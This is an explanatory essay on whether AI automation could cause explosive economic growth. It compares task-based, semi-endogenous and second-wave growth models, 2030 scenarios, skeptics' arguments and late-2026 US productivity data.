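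This outcome has the lowest growth rate, but people could still become much richer. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at the other 97 percent of tasks and the whole workforce moves to the remaining 3 percent. Based on Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, income per person would rise about 18-fold, even if people never improved. At 2 percent a year, that much growth takes more than 140 years.

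If the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share of income can stay near its present level even when machines do almost all tasks. New automation raises capital's share, but better machines make their output cheaper, which lowers it, and the two effects offset each other.

In the slow case, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether or not it eventually explodes. Seven decades of ordinary growth would therefore be no evidence against an explosion, and neither would a stable capital share.

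### Automation much faster than in the past

The simulations assume that automation will continue at its historical pace, but critics doubt that this will hold for AI. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning began to carry over from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. The same critic expects general-purpose robots to take over most physical work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

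When the capital share is stable, income per person in the model grows at roughly the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, plus the rate of human improvement. Growth of 30 percent would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, around twelve times the historical rate and five times the rate in the computer industry. After a decade at that pace, people would do only about 2.4 percent of tasks, down from 19 percent.

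Automating a task can also take a long time after machines first manage it. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a successful 2005 race organised by DARPA, a US military research agency. This is a reason to expect delays, but it is only one example, and the software in those cars was built for a single job.

Some human tasks may not be bottlenecks for the feedback loop. Bayesian Investor concedes that dementia care and professional sport may resist automation, but argues that firms do not need them to expand production. Machines could multiply as long as they could do research, mine, build and supply energy. Total output would still grow more slowly than the number of machines, because people also want care and entertainment. As with the loop in computer hardware, explosive growth could begin in machine production and reach incomes much later.

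### Research that targets the bottleneck

In the simulations, every new idea improves machines by the same percentage at all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Rising wages do speed up automation in the model, but research cannot target the tasks that are hardest to automate. If it could, the outcome in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks would be less likely, since the pay for those tasks would keep rising until somebody automated them. Targeted research would not help with tasks that people want other people to do.

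Coey also notes that the model has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. It has a single stock of ideas with a β of 3, whereas estimates for AI software are closer to 1. A separate loop could make AI advance much faster than other technology. With σ below 1, however, faster AI progress raises output only slightly unless the better AI can also do new tasks. Coey's related proposal to add digital workers has the same limit.

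AI could also raise r by helping scientists choose better projects or build on earlier work. Raising r from 0.33 to 0.36 would lift Φ in the slow case from 0.95 to about 1.03, past the threshold, although growth would still accelerate very slowly at first.

Coey also suggests considering tasks that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine does either all of a task or none of it, and that people improve at their own tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI tools made an electrician or a teacher 2 percent more productive each year, growth in the scenario where people keep some tasks would level off at 2 percent a year instead of 0.5.

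### Ways of working that remove a task

A firm can also escape a bottleneck by reorganising its work so that it no longer needs the task. Email made sorting and carrying letters unnecessary rather than automating those tasks. Jones and Tonetti instead fix the list of tasks and treat new technology as new procedures for the same ones. For example, people once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

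Their measurements leave out tasks that disappeared between 1950 and today, because the instructions to ChatGPT asked for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist. This probably makes past bottlenecks look more persistent than they were. But the list also leaves out tasks that technology created for people, such as repairing computers, and including those would lower the measured share of automation.

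Estimates of σ have a similar weakness, because they measure how easily firms could replace people with the machines of the time. Replacing people is hard in a factory designed around human workers, but might be much easier in one designed around machines. σ would not necessarily rise, though, and the falling income share of computers suggests that decades of reorganisation did not raise it above 1.

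Explosive growth is possible even with a low σ if automation keeps accelerating, because growth also depends on the share of tasks left to people. Fast enough automation preserves the explosion that Davidson and colleagues simulated. If machines take over a constant 5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, growth at σ = 0.3 settles at about 7 percent a year plus the rate of human improvement. If that percentage keeps rising because machines also do the research, the growth rate rises too. Once machines can do every necessary task, a shortage of people no longer limits output.

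## Models in which growth does not need a growing population

Almost every forecast of AI's effect on growth uses a semi-endogenous model, in which growth fades unless research effort keeps rising. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, which summarizes the 2025 working paper *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*, Trammell worries that forecasters have relied too much on these models, because many growth theorists belong to another school. Those theorists agree that research has expanded enormously without speeding up growth, but they think the extra research went into a wider range of products.

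In these models, income per person keeps growing even when the population does not. Trammell calls them second-wave endogenous growth models; the first wave was Romer's model and its relatives. Other economists call them Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new products displace old ones.

### More people, more products

The first such model, in Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), builds on the museum curator Seabury Gilfillan's observation that inventors tend to solve the same problem in many different ways. For example, James Watt invented a mechanism to guide the piston rod of his steam engine, and in a 1901 book Gilfillan found 20 ways to do the same job.

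A larger population makes each product more profitable, which attracts firms with alternatives. They keep entering until profits again only just cover the cost of developing a product. If the population doubles, so does the number of products, M, and each firm ends up with the same sales and the same research budget as before. Total research effort has doubled, but research per product has not changed. Each product therefore keeps improving at the same rate:

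growth of product quality = constant × (R/M)^λ

This is Romer's equation, with β = 0, applied to each product separately. Consumers also benefit from variety:

income per person = quality × M^(1/(θ−1))

Here θ (theta) measures how easily one product can replace another. At θ = 4, doubling the number of products raises income per person by 26 percent. Since M grows as fast as the population,

growth of income per person = growth of quality + n/(θ−1)

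If n is zero, the second term disappears and growth continues at the rate at which products improve. Population growth of 0.7 percent a year adds a constant 0.23 percentage points to annual growth. The semi-endogenous formula r × n happens to give nearly the same number, but in that model it is all of long-run growth. In the second-wave equation, a population shrinking by 0.6 percent a year would subtract only 0.2 points.

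### Products that run out of improvements

Young's model conflicts with the measurements by Bloom and colleagues, who found that steady improvement takes more and more research even within a single product such as corn. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, reply that firms can abandon a product that has become too hard to improve. For example, film cameras developed from simple boxes into sophisticated reflex cameras, until little was left to improve. The digital camera then arrived, with sensors and software that engineers had barely begun to work on.

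In this model, new firms invent products and existing firms improve them. Each product eventually can no longer be improved, on average after about four years in the calibration. Its quality then stays constant while average quality rises, and the firm closes when its product falls to 87 percent of the average. New products also enter at 87 percent of the average, but they can still be improved. Research productivity collapses for each individual product, while the economy as a whole grows steadily.

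The calibration uses US data on business sizes and closures. Its results for different rates of population growth look very unlike those of the semi-endogenous formula:

| Population growth | Long-run income growth, semi-endogenous (r = 0.32) | Long-run income growth, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32% | 2.00% |
| 0.7% | 0.22% | 1.93% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.78% |

The calibration assumes that the familiar 2 percent growth rate is already the permanent rate, so the last column is not independent evidence that growth would continue. Jones attributes most of that 2 percent to temporary sources such as rising education. Young also warned that growth could have been well above its sustainable rate while research was expanding.

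The model also assumes constant difficulty, but in inventing products rather than improving them. Inventing a product always takes the same amount of labour, however advanced the economy is, and the new product always starts at the same fraction of the current average quality. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues acknowledge that if new products started at a fixed level of quality instead, the model would become semi-endogenous again. They support their assumption with evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than older ones did. This evidence shows that newcomers benefit from earlier progress, but not that they benefit in full proportion to it.

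A rising share of people in research is a harder problem for this school than a rising population. The share of US output spent on research, software and entertainment has risen about sixfold since the 1930s. If the number of products had only kept pace with the population, research per product would also have risen about sixfold, and with λ = 1 so would the growth rate. A 2006 study by Laincz and Peretto, cited by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, found that the number of research workers per US firm had been roughly stable. This is hard to reconcile with Jones's figures, in which US research employment grew about three times as fast as the population from 1981 to 2003. Either the number of products grew much faster than the population, or additional research on a product achieves very little.

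The two schools also disagree about whether subsidies can change long-run growth. In the calibrated model, a 10 percent subsidy for improving existing products raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point, while a 10 percent subsidy for inventing new ones lowers it by 0.43 points, because more competitors mean less profit from improvements. In Jones's model, neither subsidy would change the long-run growth rate. In principle, the effects of past subsidies could therefore show which school is right, but an economy can take so long to adjust that a permanent change in growth is hard to tell from a temporary one.

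### Tests on historical data

A more direct test puts both theories into one equation:

dA/dt = constant × (R/M^κ)^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent κ (kappa) measures how much a growing range of products dilutes research. Second-wave theory predicts that κ is 1 and β is 0, while semi-endogenous theory predicts that κ is 0 and β is positive.

Ang and Madsen (2015), in *What Drives Ideas Production Across the World?*, used an equation of this kind to obtain their β of 0.02, which is very close to the second-wave prediction. Almeida and colleagues report that the estimated effect of product variety was −0.013. The negative sign also fits the theory, but the size of the effect means little until it is compared with the positive effect of additional research. Ang and Madsen concluded that the two effects cancel, and that the growing range of products had absorbed the research that came with a growing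 population.

The test uses population in place of the number of products, because nobody has a count of products going back to 1870, when the data begin. It therefore shows at most that larger populations needed more research for the same growth. Product variety could be the reason, but so could duplicated work or a growing bureaucracy.

Herzer, by contrast, found strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth when comparing the two theories with methods meant to avoid limitations of earlier tests. Ziesemer (2018), in *Can we have growth when population is stagnant?*, points out that most tests do not separate long-run growth from the transition towards it, and that they treat population growth as given even though income may affect it. Adjustment takes decades or centuries, so 140 years of data may not be enough.

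### The need for exact values

Critics object that second-wave models produce steady growth only under knife-edge conditions. Research on each product must get neither harder nor easier (β = 0), and the number of products must grow exactly as fast as the population. If β is slightly positive, growth in quality eventually fades. If the number of products grows more slowly than the population, research per product rises and growth accelerates forever. Young conceded that population has exactly no effect on long-run growth only in a special case. If having more choice made buyers care less about quality, a larger population would slow growth.

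Over a century, small departures from these values hardly matter. Suppose products improve by 1.8 percent a year. If research per product is constant and β is 0.2, that rate would take about 280 years to halve. If the population grew by 0.7 percent a year and the number of products grew a tenth more slowly, the rate would take about a thousand years to double. However, with constant research per product, a β of 3.1 would halve the rate in 18 years, so the theory works only if β is near zero, though it need not be exactly zero.

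Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, replied with a model in which growth is constant over a range of parameter values. In this model, better knowledge can raise output more than proportionally, which would normally make growth explosive. But higher profits attract new firms, each firm's market share shrinks, and the reward for further improvement falls back to its old level. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, extend the result to the case where knowledge raises output less than proportionally. In that case, some firms leave and the rest gain market share.

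In Massari and Peretto's version, if returns are increasing, economies far from their long-run growth rate should return to it more slowly than those close to it. They estimated this pattern for a group of countries since the industrial revolution and found increasing returns. Taken at face value, this result means that only the entry of new firms has prevented explosive growth.

### Too much variety

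Davidson noticed in 2021 that, for most parameter values, growth in Peretto's model would become hyperbolic if the range of products stopped expanding. Trammell later found that this problem affects nearly all second-wave models and gets worse if the range shrinks.

Two features of the models combine to cause it. Larger quantities of the remaining products can make up for lost variety, and concentrating research on fewer products makes each one improve faster. The next table applies the simple equations above to a constant population, with θ at 4, λ at 1 and quality initially growing by 1.8 percent a year:

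| Products kept | Immediate loss of income | Growth of quality afterwards | Time until income overtakes its old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 21% | 3.6% a year | 13 years |
| One in 10 | 54% | 18% a year | 5 years |
| One in 100 | 78% | 180% a year | 10 months |

Larger cuts bring a net gain sooner. Taken literally, most of these models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in arbitrarily little time by shrinking its range of products towards zero. In reality, the number of products cannot shrink forever and researchers need time to change fields, but even the first row describes a cut whose benefits would far exceed its costs. Firms sharing a product could not earn back the cost of the research, so the government would have to fund it. Trammell finds it implausible that every country, company and charity has overlooked such an opportunity.

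*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a Stanford working paper, estimates that permanently returning to the product variety of the early modern period would be as valuable as a roughly hundredfold rise in income. It concludes that the growing range of products is not the main reason growth has not accelerated.

The models might be wrong about how much people value new products. In an interview for Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, Trammell imagines an economy whose only consumer good is horses. Ten horses are better than five, but perhaps no number of horses is as good as what an ordinary American can buy today. If so, cutting variety would be a terrible idea. But valuing variety this much makes steady growth harder to explain, because people who have had enough of the old products would value each expansion of the range more than the last. To keep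 measured growth constant, the model would need a trend that exactly offsets this, such as new products that are ever more expensive to make at first, and critics already object to exact balances of this kind.

### What automation would do

Trammell sees two ways to accept second-wave theory despite the problem of excess variety, and they have opposite implications for automated research.

In Young's model, additional research on the same product soon adds little, because the research labour needed for an improvement rises exponentially with the improvement's size. Suppose that each round of improvement takes ten years, that θ is 4, and that quality grows by 2 percent a year. Doubling the labour used to develop each product raises annual quality growth to 4.1 percent. A thousand times as much labour raises it to 15 percent, and a million times as much raises it to only 21 percent.

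In the extreme case, a product cannot improve faster than some maximum rate g, no matter how many people or machines work on it. Under full automation, robots could still build more robots, so output would grow exponentially even without better technology. Better technology would raise the rate at which robots multiply, but that rate would grow by at most g a year. Trammell concludes that output would grow at most double-exponentially, like e^(e^(gt)). If g were 2 percent, the growth rate would double every 35 years, and if g were 10 percent, every 7 years. Growth would therefore not be hyperbolic, even if automation were far above the threshold in the semi-endogenous models.

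This ceiling holds only if a wider range of products doesn't make robots cheaper to build. In Young's model, product varieties are inputs to production, so adding more makes the whole economy more productive. If robots were also made from these inputs, doubling the number of robots would more than double output, and growth could become explosive.

Research on a product plausibly has some maximum speed, just as no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. But the limit removes the problem of excess variety only if it matters at today's level of research, not just at a million times that level. If halving the range of products raised quality growth only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent, the faster growth would still make up for the lost variety in a little over a century. The Stanford working paper calls such severely diminishing returns empirically questionable. Even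 Young's model does not fully avoid the problem. Young compared the market with a planner who maximizes welfare, and the planner develops fewer products and improves them faster. With the values above and a discount rate of 4 percent a year, the planner would keep fewer than one product in 300 and get quality growth of about 14 percent a year.

The other possibility is that economies really have been this inefficient. Explosive growth would then have been possible all along if firms had not each needed their own product to earn a profit. Automated researchers could cause it just by coordinating their work on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of generations ago. They would not have this effect if competing firms employed them, because the firms would spread them over more products, as they do with people. Trammell considers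 this second possibility much less plausible than the first.

Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in research productivity. The weaknesses of the second-wave models support this view, because they make it hard to believe that 1.8 percent growth would continue with a constant population. But new products may partly restore the scope for improvement, in which case the true β could still be below 3.1.

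### Rent-seeking and red tape

Some accounts blame social or institutional causes rather than difficulty or variety. Dinopoulos and Syropoulos proposed in 2007 that a larger population brings more rent-seeking (effort spent capturing income instead of creating it), which offsets the gain in research capacity. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison suggested in 2019 that red tape and changes in culture have made researchers much less productive. This idea helped launch the "progress studies" movement, which looks for ways to restore the institutions that once let small numbers of researchers achieve a lot.

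In the same interview, Trammell describes a recent paper by James Bessen and a co-author, which argues that ideas have not become harder to find but that new research increasingly takes business from earlier research. If Amazon's customers would otherwise have shopped at Walmart for almost the same price, Amazon can earn billions from its logistics research while adding little to total output. Trammell is not sure the paper is entirely right. A model that allows only for rising difficulty would count such losses as part of β.

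Automation would help with some of these problems more than others. Machines could take over the paperwork that keeps scientists from their research, but a drug designed by a machine would still have to wait for the same approvals. If companies mostly use research to win customers from one another, cheaper research could help them do so faster, with little gain in output.

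## How soon growth would speed up

An economy that crosses the threshold for explosive growth may still take decades to speed up noticeably. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, income grows by little more than 2 percent a year for decades, whether or not it eventually explodes. How long the acceleration takes depends on how far the economy is past the threshold and how fast technology was advancing when it got there.

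### From a jump in automation to infinite output

Davidson and colleagues simulate this delay by raising automation in a single step and counting the years until output becomes infinite. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else, that takes about six years. If AI does the same share of every kind of work, it takes about nine years at 20 percent automation and about 16 years at 15 percent, just above the 13 percent threshold. These times are measured from the jump in automation, so they don't predict a calendar date.

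The delays are short partly because technology is already improving quickly when the jump comes. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues also consider research inputs that grow only with a population growing by 1 percent a year. Each technology then starts at a growth rate of r × n, far below the rates of recent years:

| Technology | r | Starting growth at n = 1% | At n = 0.7% | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
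| General technology | 0.32 | 0.3% | 0.2% | about 1% |
| Software | 1 | 1% | 0.7% | about 150% |
| Hardware | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | about 30% |

When automation is equal everywhere, the delay from such a start has a simple formula. It assumes that λ is 1, that capital keeps pace with output and that the jump itself adds no research effort:

years until output is infinite = (1/n) × ln(F/(F−1)), where F = 6.54 × f/(1−f)

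F measures the strength of the feedback. If all research effort rises by 1 percent, the resulting technology eventually supplies enough AI labour to raise research effort by another F percent. An explosion requires F above 1. The figure of 6.54 is the sum of r_S, r_H and r_A/0.6. Halving n doubles the time before growth speeds up.

The next table compares the published simulation with this formula. Automation is unequal in the first row, so that row comes from solving the same equations numerically.

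| Work that AI does | Davidson and colleagues | Inputs growing 10% a year | 1% a year | 0.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of the rest | 6 years | 6 years | 62 years | 89 years |
| 20% of everything | 9 years | 9 years | 95 years | 135 years |
| 15% of everything | 16 years | 20 years | 200 years | 290 years |

Research inputs that grow by about 10 percent a year roughly reproduce the published dates. If inputs grow by 0.7 percent, the same automation takes generations to have the same effect. In the 20 percent case, income per person at first grows by about 1.5 percent a year. That rate takes 52 years to double, so the growth figures would not look unusual even in the fiftieth year. Output becomes infinite 83 years after that doubling.

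Such long delays would apply only if automation arrived after research staff, budgets and chips had stopped growing faster than the population. All three are still growing faster. Automation could also cause a large, immediate increase in research effort. A tenfold increase in all three kinds of research would shorten the wait from 135 years to 21.

### A rise to a high constant rate

Growth could also speed up a great deal and then settle at a constant rate. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) describes a calculator in which machines take over human tasks along an S-shaped curve lasting 15 years. Growth starts at 2 percent a year, reaches about 4.4 percent after five years and 7.7 percent halfway through the transition, and settles at 18 percent. The 15 years allow a few years for AI research and software, plus roughly a decade for factories, power supply, regulation and reorganisation.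 Latham-Proença treats the 15 years as a rough estimate and shows results for transitions of 5 to 30 years.

The final rate comes from a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which machines can do all work. Each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests 56 percent of its output, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. Capital and output therefore grow by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 percent a year. Population growth does not affect this rate, because machines can build more machines without human workers. The rate stays constant only because technological progress does not speed up, and Latham-Proença acknowledges that automated research could make the growth rate keep rising.

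If machines take over only 75 or 50 percent of the tasks that people do now, the calculator gives final growth of 12.1 or 7.7 percent. These two figures are less convincing as lasting rates, because they come from interpolating between 2 and 18 percent. In the task model behind the calculator, capital has diminishing returns as long as people still do some necessary tasks, so growth would eventually fall back towards its old rate unless technology also advanced faster.

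### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three possible paths for the US economy, looking only as far as 2030, and attach no probabilities to them. Their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, was written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. All three paths start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and people use it for 10 percent of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work.

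| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
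| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

Faster research adds almost nothing to growth, even in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent. The effect is small because the model uses the β of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues, physical tasks still limit research, and additional ideas accumulate slowly. Nearly all of the additional growth comes from AI doing existing cognitive work and from the investment that this attracts. This growth continues only while there is more such work for AI to take over, so the 15 percent rate lasts only a few years.

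The model cannot produce explosive growth because it leaves out important feedback between research and automation. Korinek and Jones have each co-written models that do produce it. Korinek and colleagues describe their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely lower bound. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

The extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years. Few technologies have spread that fast, though AI has already spread unusually quickly. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, the median answers implied growth close to that in the substantial scenario. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

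### The case for slower change

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep exploding but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that it is not a forecast. They are responding to predictions such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent.

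They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

At 2 percent growth a year, income takes about 116 years to rise tenfold, so growth of 16.6 percent would fit more than a century of progress into 15 years. But growth would not speed up all at once. If it climbed steadily from 2 percent, it would have to reach about 7.5 percent in the fifteenth year just to double income over those 15 years. Moll and Imas's baseline is therefore compatible with growth well above 5 percent by the early 2040s.

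The arithmetic is a useful check on careless predictions, but it cannot show that fast growth is impossible. Moll and Imas agree that a standard textbook model produces an explosion if machines replace enough labour. They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
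- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The first two assumptions are the hardest to satisfy, since they require that no important bottleneck remains. The fifth does not seem necessary. Growth reaches 15 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario with hardly any contribution from research, and 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's model through machines that build machines. The assumptions also depend on one another, because fast automation would itself raise the return on investment, so a long list of them makes fast growth look less likely than it is.

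Epoch AI's growth model has the opposite problem. By default, it predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which its creators consider extremely unlikely, so the model is poor evidence about when growth would speed up. The default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, but growth usually accelerates greatly even with much tighter bottlenecks. The creators therefore added optional features that slow growth, such as investors who are uncertain about AI and developers who invest too little because others capture part of the value of their research.

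The disagreement has led to a bet, whose terms appear in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 that US income per person will not grow by 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 that it will. Both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent, so the bet shows only that MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. Even if Moll's side wins, explosive growth could still come after 2033.

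Further argument may not settle the disagreement between the two camps. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that they have continued to disagree widely even when they had an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views about AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of 2 percent growth needs much stronger evidence to expect faster growth than someone who starts from the recent progress of AI.

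### Whether consumers would buy enough

Moll and Imas's third assumption, that somebody buys the output, has a counterpart in research. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul 2026), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that is invested. The consumer market would shrink, which could deprive AI innovators of the returns that pay for their work. In this account, the investment boom, rather than satiation, weakens the incentive to innovate.

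The effect of weak consumer demand depends on whether consumption shrinks in absolute terms or only as a share of output. If investment rises from 20 percent of output to the 56 percent in Korinek and Suh's scenario, consumption falls from 80 to 44 percent. Output then has to grow by 82 percent before people consume as much as they did before, which takes less than four years at 18 percent growth. Weak demand could therefore delay an acceleration, but it would prevent one only if innovators gave up during those years or if the cost of innovation rose along with total output.

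The economist Diane Coyle makes a broader argument about demand in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). She expects AI's share of GDP to shrink as its output becomes abundant, as happened with electricity and printing, while people spend more on human relationships and handmade goods. The working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-nineteenth century to under half a second in the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing is 0.5 percent.

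This is the pattern we would expect if σ is below 1. But the comparison is limited because better AI, unlike cheap electricity, might learn to do the work that remains expensive.

### Growth and productivity in late 2026

AI output is already growing explosively. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year, or over 21-fold. These figures imply that the price of a given amount of AI work fell by almost 90 percent a year.

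The wider economy has changed far less. US output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly figures are noisy, and growth over the whole year was 2.4 percent. The first estimate, in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower still.

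| Period | Growth of US output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Productivity has clearly grown faster than in the 2010s, but only at about its average rate since 1947. The period of faster growth also began three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

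Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The series measures the labour share differently from the models in which it is 0.6.) The fall is consistent with machines replacing people, but the share also falls whenever pay rises more slowly than productivity, whatever the reason. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent over the past year.

Much of AI's measurable effect has come through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. These figures refer to the level of GDP, not its yearly growth, and exclude any productivity gain. Furman sees signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable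 and not large". In late November, Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that he was still waiting for AI's productivity boom.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office assumed for the first time that AI would measurably raise output per worker, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS warns that policies relying on these gains will be far more expensive if the gains do not arrive.

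Current growth figures rule out a large acceleration so far, but they are little help in predicting the next few years. Anthropic's three scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

The three scenarios should differ sooner in how much people use AI at work. On the paths Korinek and colleagues assume, people would be using AI for about 12 percent of the work it can affect by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 16 percent in the substantial one and 19 percent in the extreme one. Telling these apart would require better measurements than exist today, since even the 10 percent starting value all three share is a rough judgement from surveys of firms.
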